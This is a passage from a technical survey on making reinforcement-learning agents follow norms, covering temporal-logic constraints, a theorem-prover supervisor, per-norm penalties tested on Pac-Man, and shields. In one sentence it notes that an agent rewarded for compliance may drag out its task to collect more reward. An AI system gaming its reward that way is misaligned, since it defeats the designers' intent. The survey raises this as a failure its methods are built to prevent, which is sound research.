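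But a suitable reward may not exist, since some LTL requirements can't be captured by any Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state or step. One obstacle is discounting. Suppose a robot can reach its goal for certain in 10 steps, or with probability 0.5 in one step, and gets a reward of 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the certain route is worth 0.35 and the gamble 0.45, so the robot gambles, although the certain route is the better way to satisfy "eventually reach the goal". With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot prefers the certain route. But if that route takes 100 steps, it is worth only 0.37 and the gamble nearly 0.5, so the robot gambles again. For any discount factor below 1, the robot will prefer the gamble if the certain route is long enough.

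This limit doesn't automatically extend to PCTL, because each of the two logics can express things that the other can't. If it does, designers would have to fall back on assigning values to whole histories, which Makarova and Abbas concede is circular. The earlier example of three actions that reach a goal with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, under a bound of 0.75, shows the circularity. A designer can assign 1 to every history that begins with either of the first two actions and 0 to all others. Optimal behavior then guarantees the obligation's content. But the designer had to check which actions meet the bound before assigning these values, so the values only repeat the result of that check.

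The alternative is to accept that some obligations come from outside the reward. Van Berkel and Lyon's models without utilities allow this, since they mark certain choices as ideal. In practice, the algorithms already work this way. Makarova and Abbas remark that their theorem and its proof do not use the purely stit part of the logic. The algorithm solves an optimization problem with a PCTL constraint, which would be the same problem if the constraint were a technical requirement with no moral significance.

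### Supervisors and penalties

Other researchers start from norms that are independent of the reward. Neufeld and colleagues describe a normative supervisor that leaves the trained policy unchanged and filters its actions while the agent is running. At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover determines which actions comply. If none do, the supervisor offers the actions that count as the lesser evil.

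The supervisor can handle exceptions and conflicts between norms, but running a theorem prover at every step takes time. The supervisor also can't account for violations that an action will lead to later. For example, if a robot can enter a one-way aisle where every later action will block an emergency exit, the supervisor allows it to enter because entering violates no norm. The supervisor then has to choose between violations. A shield that calculates future risk would have kept the robot out of the aisle.

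Combining the two would require translating the norms into the temporal logic that shields use. Neufeld and colleagues prove that no LTL operator can express "it is obligatory that" if it must be true on exactly the paths that comply with the obligation. In their proof, denying that something is obligatory means permitting the opposite. Nobody can violate a permission, so every path complies with it. A path that complies with an obligation would then have to make both the obligation and its denial true.

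LTL can still describe the paths that comply. For "when the light is red, the car must stop", the formula is □(red ⟹ stop). For a larger set of norms, an algorithm can use the theorem prover to check every possible combination of basic statements and forbid the combinations that contain a violation. With 20 basic statements, this takes over a million queries. The resulting formula is also poorly suited to obligations that apply only after another has been violated, because it rules out that violation.

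Another option is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it violates a norm, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) do in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. A small automaton for each norm records what has happened so far, and the agent sees the automaton's state along with its own. This gives the agent the memory that the drone lacked at the checkpoint. The method penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent rewarded for complying may prolong its task to collect more rewards.

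They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, with neural networks as policies. Under a norm against eating ghosts, one type of agent reduced its violations from 3.7 per game to 0.009, while its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. A harder test added a conflicting, higher-priority norm to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Agents trained with the better of two learning methods broke this second norm in about 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one it requires.

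Earlier work calculated the size of each penalty from a strict ranking of the norms, but in a risky environment such a ranking can stop the agent from acting. For example, if avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a self-driving car should never drive. Neufeld and colleagues therefore tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and chose the one with the best overall balance. Each trial averages the results of five policies, and training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so the search can take about 2,500 core-hours.

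A probability bound deals with the garage problem more directly, because a car that must avoid collisions with probability 0.9999 may still go out. A designer can also discuss what the bound means with a regulator, whereas a penalty of 1,637 points has no comparable meaning. But the gradient methods and Makarova and Abbas's algorithm need a model with known transition probabilities, while the penalties work for an agent that learns directly from the game's images. Neufeld and colleagues report how often their agents broke a norm in 10,000 test games, but they don't prove a limit on how often the agents will break one.

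Two other groups have tried to reduce violations during learning. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little let an agent learn obligatory actions from demonstrations, and the agent committed no violations in a supermarket shopping task. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli combined reward maximization with a shield for a fragment of PCTL that allows nested probability bounds. Their method guarantees that the agent satisfies the constraint throughout training and afterwards. It comes closest to what the drone's designers wanted, although its constraints are ordinary temporal formulas with no "ought" operator.
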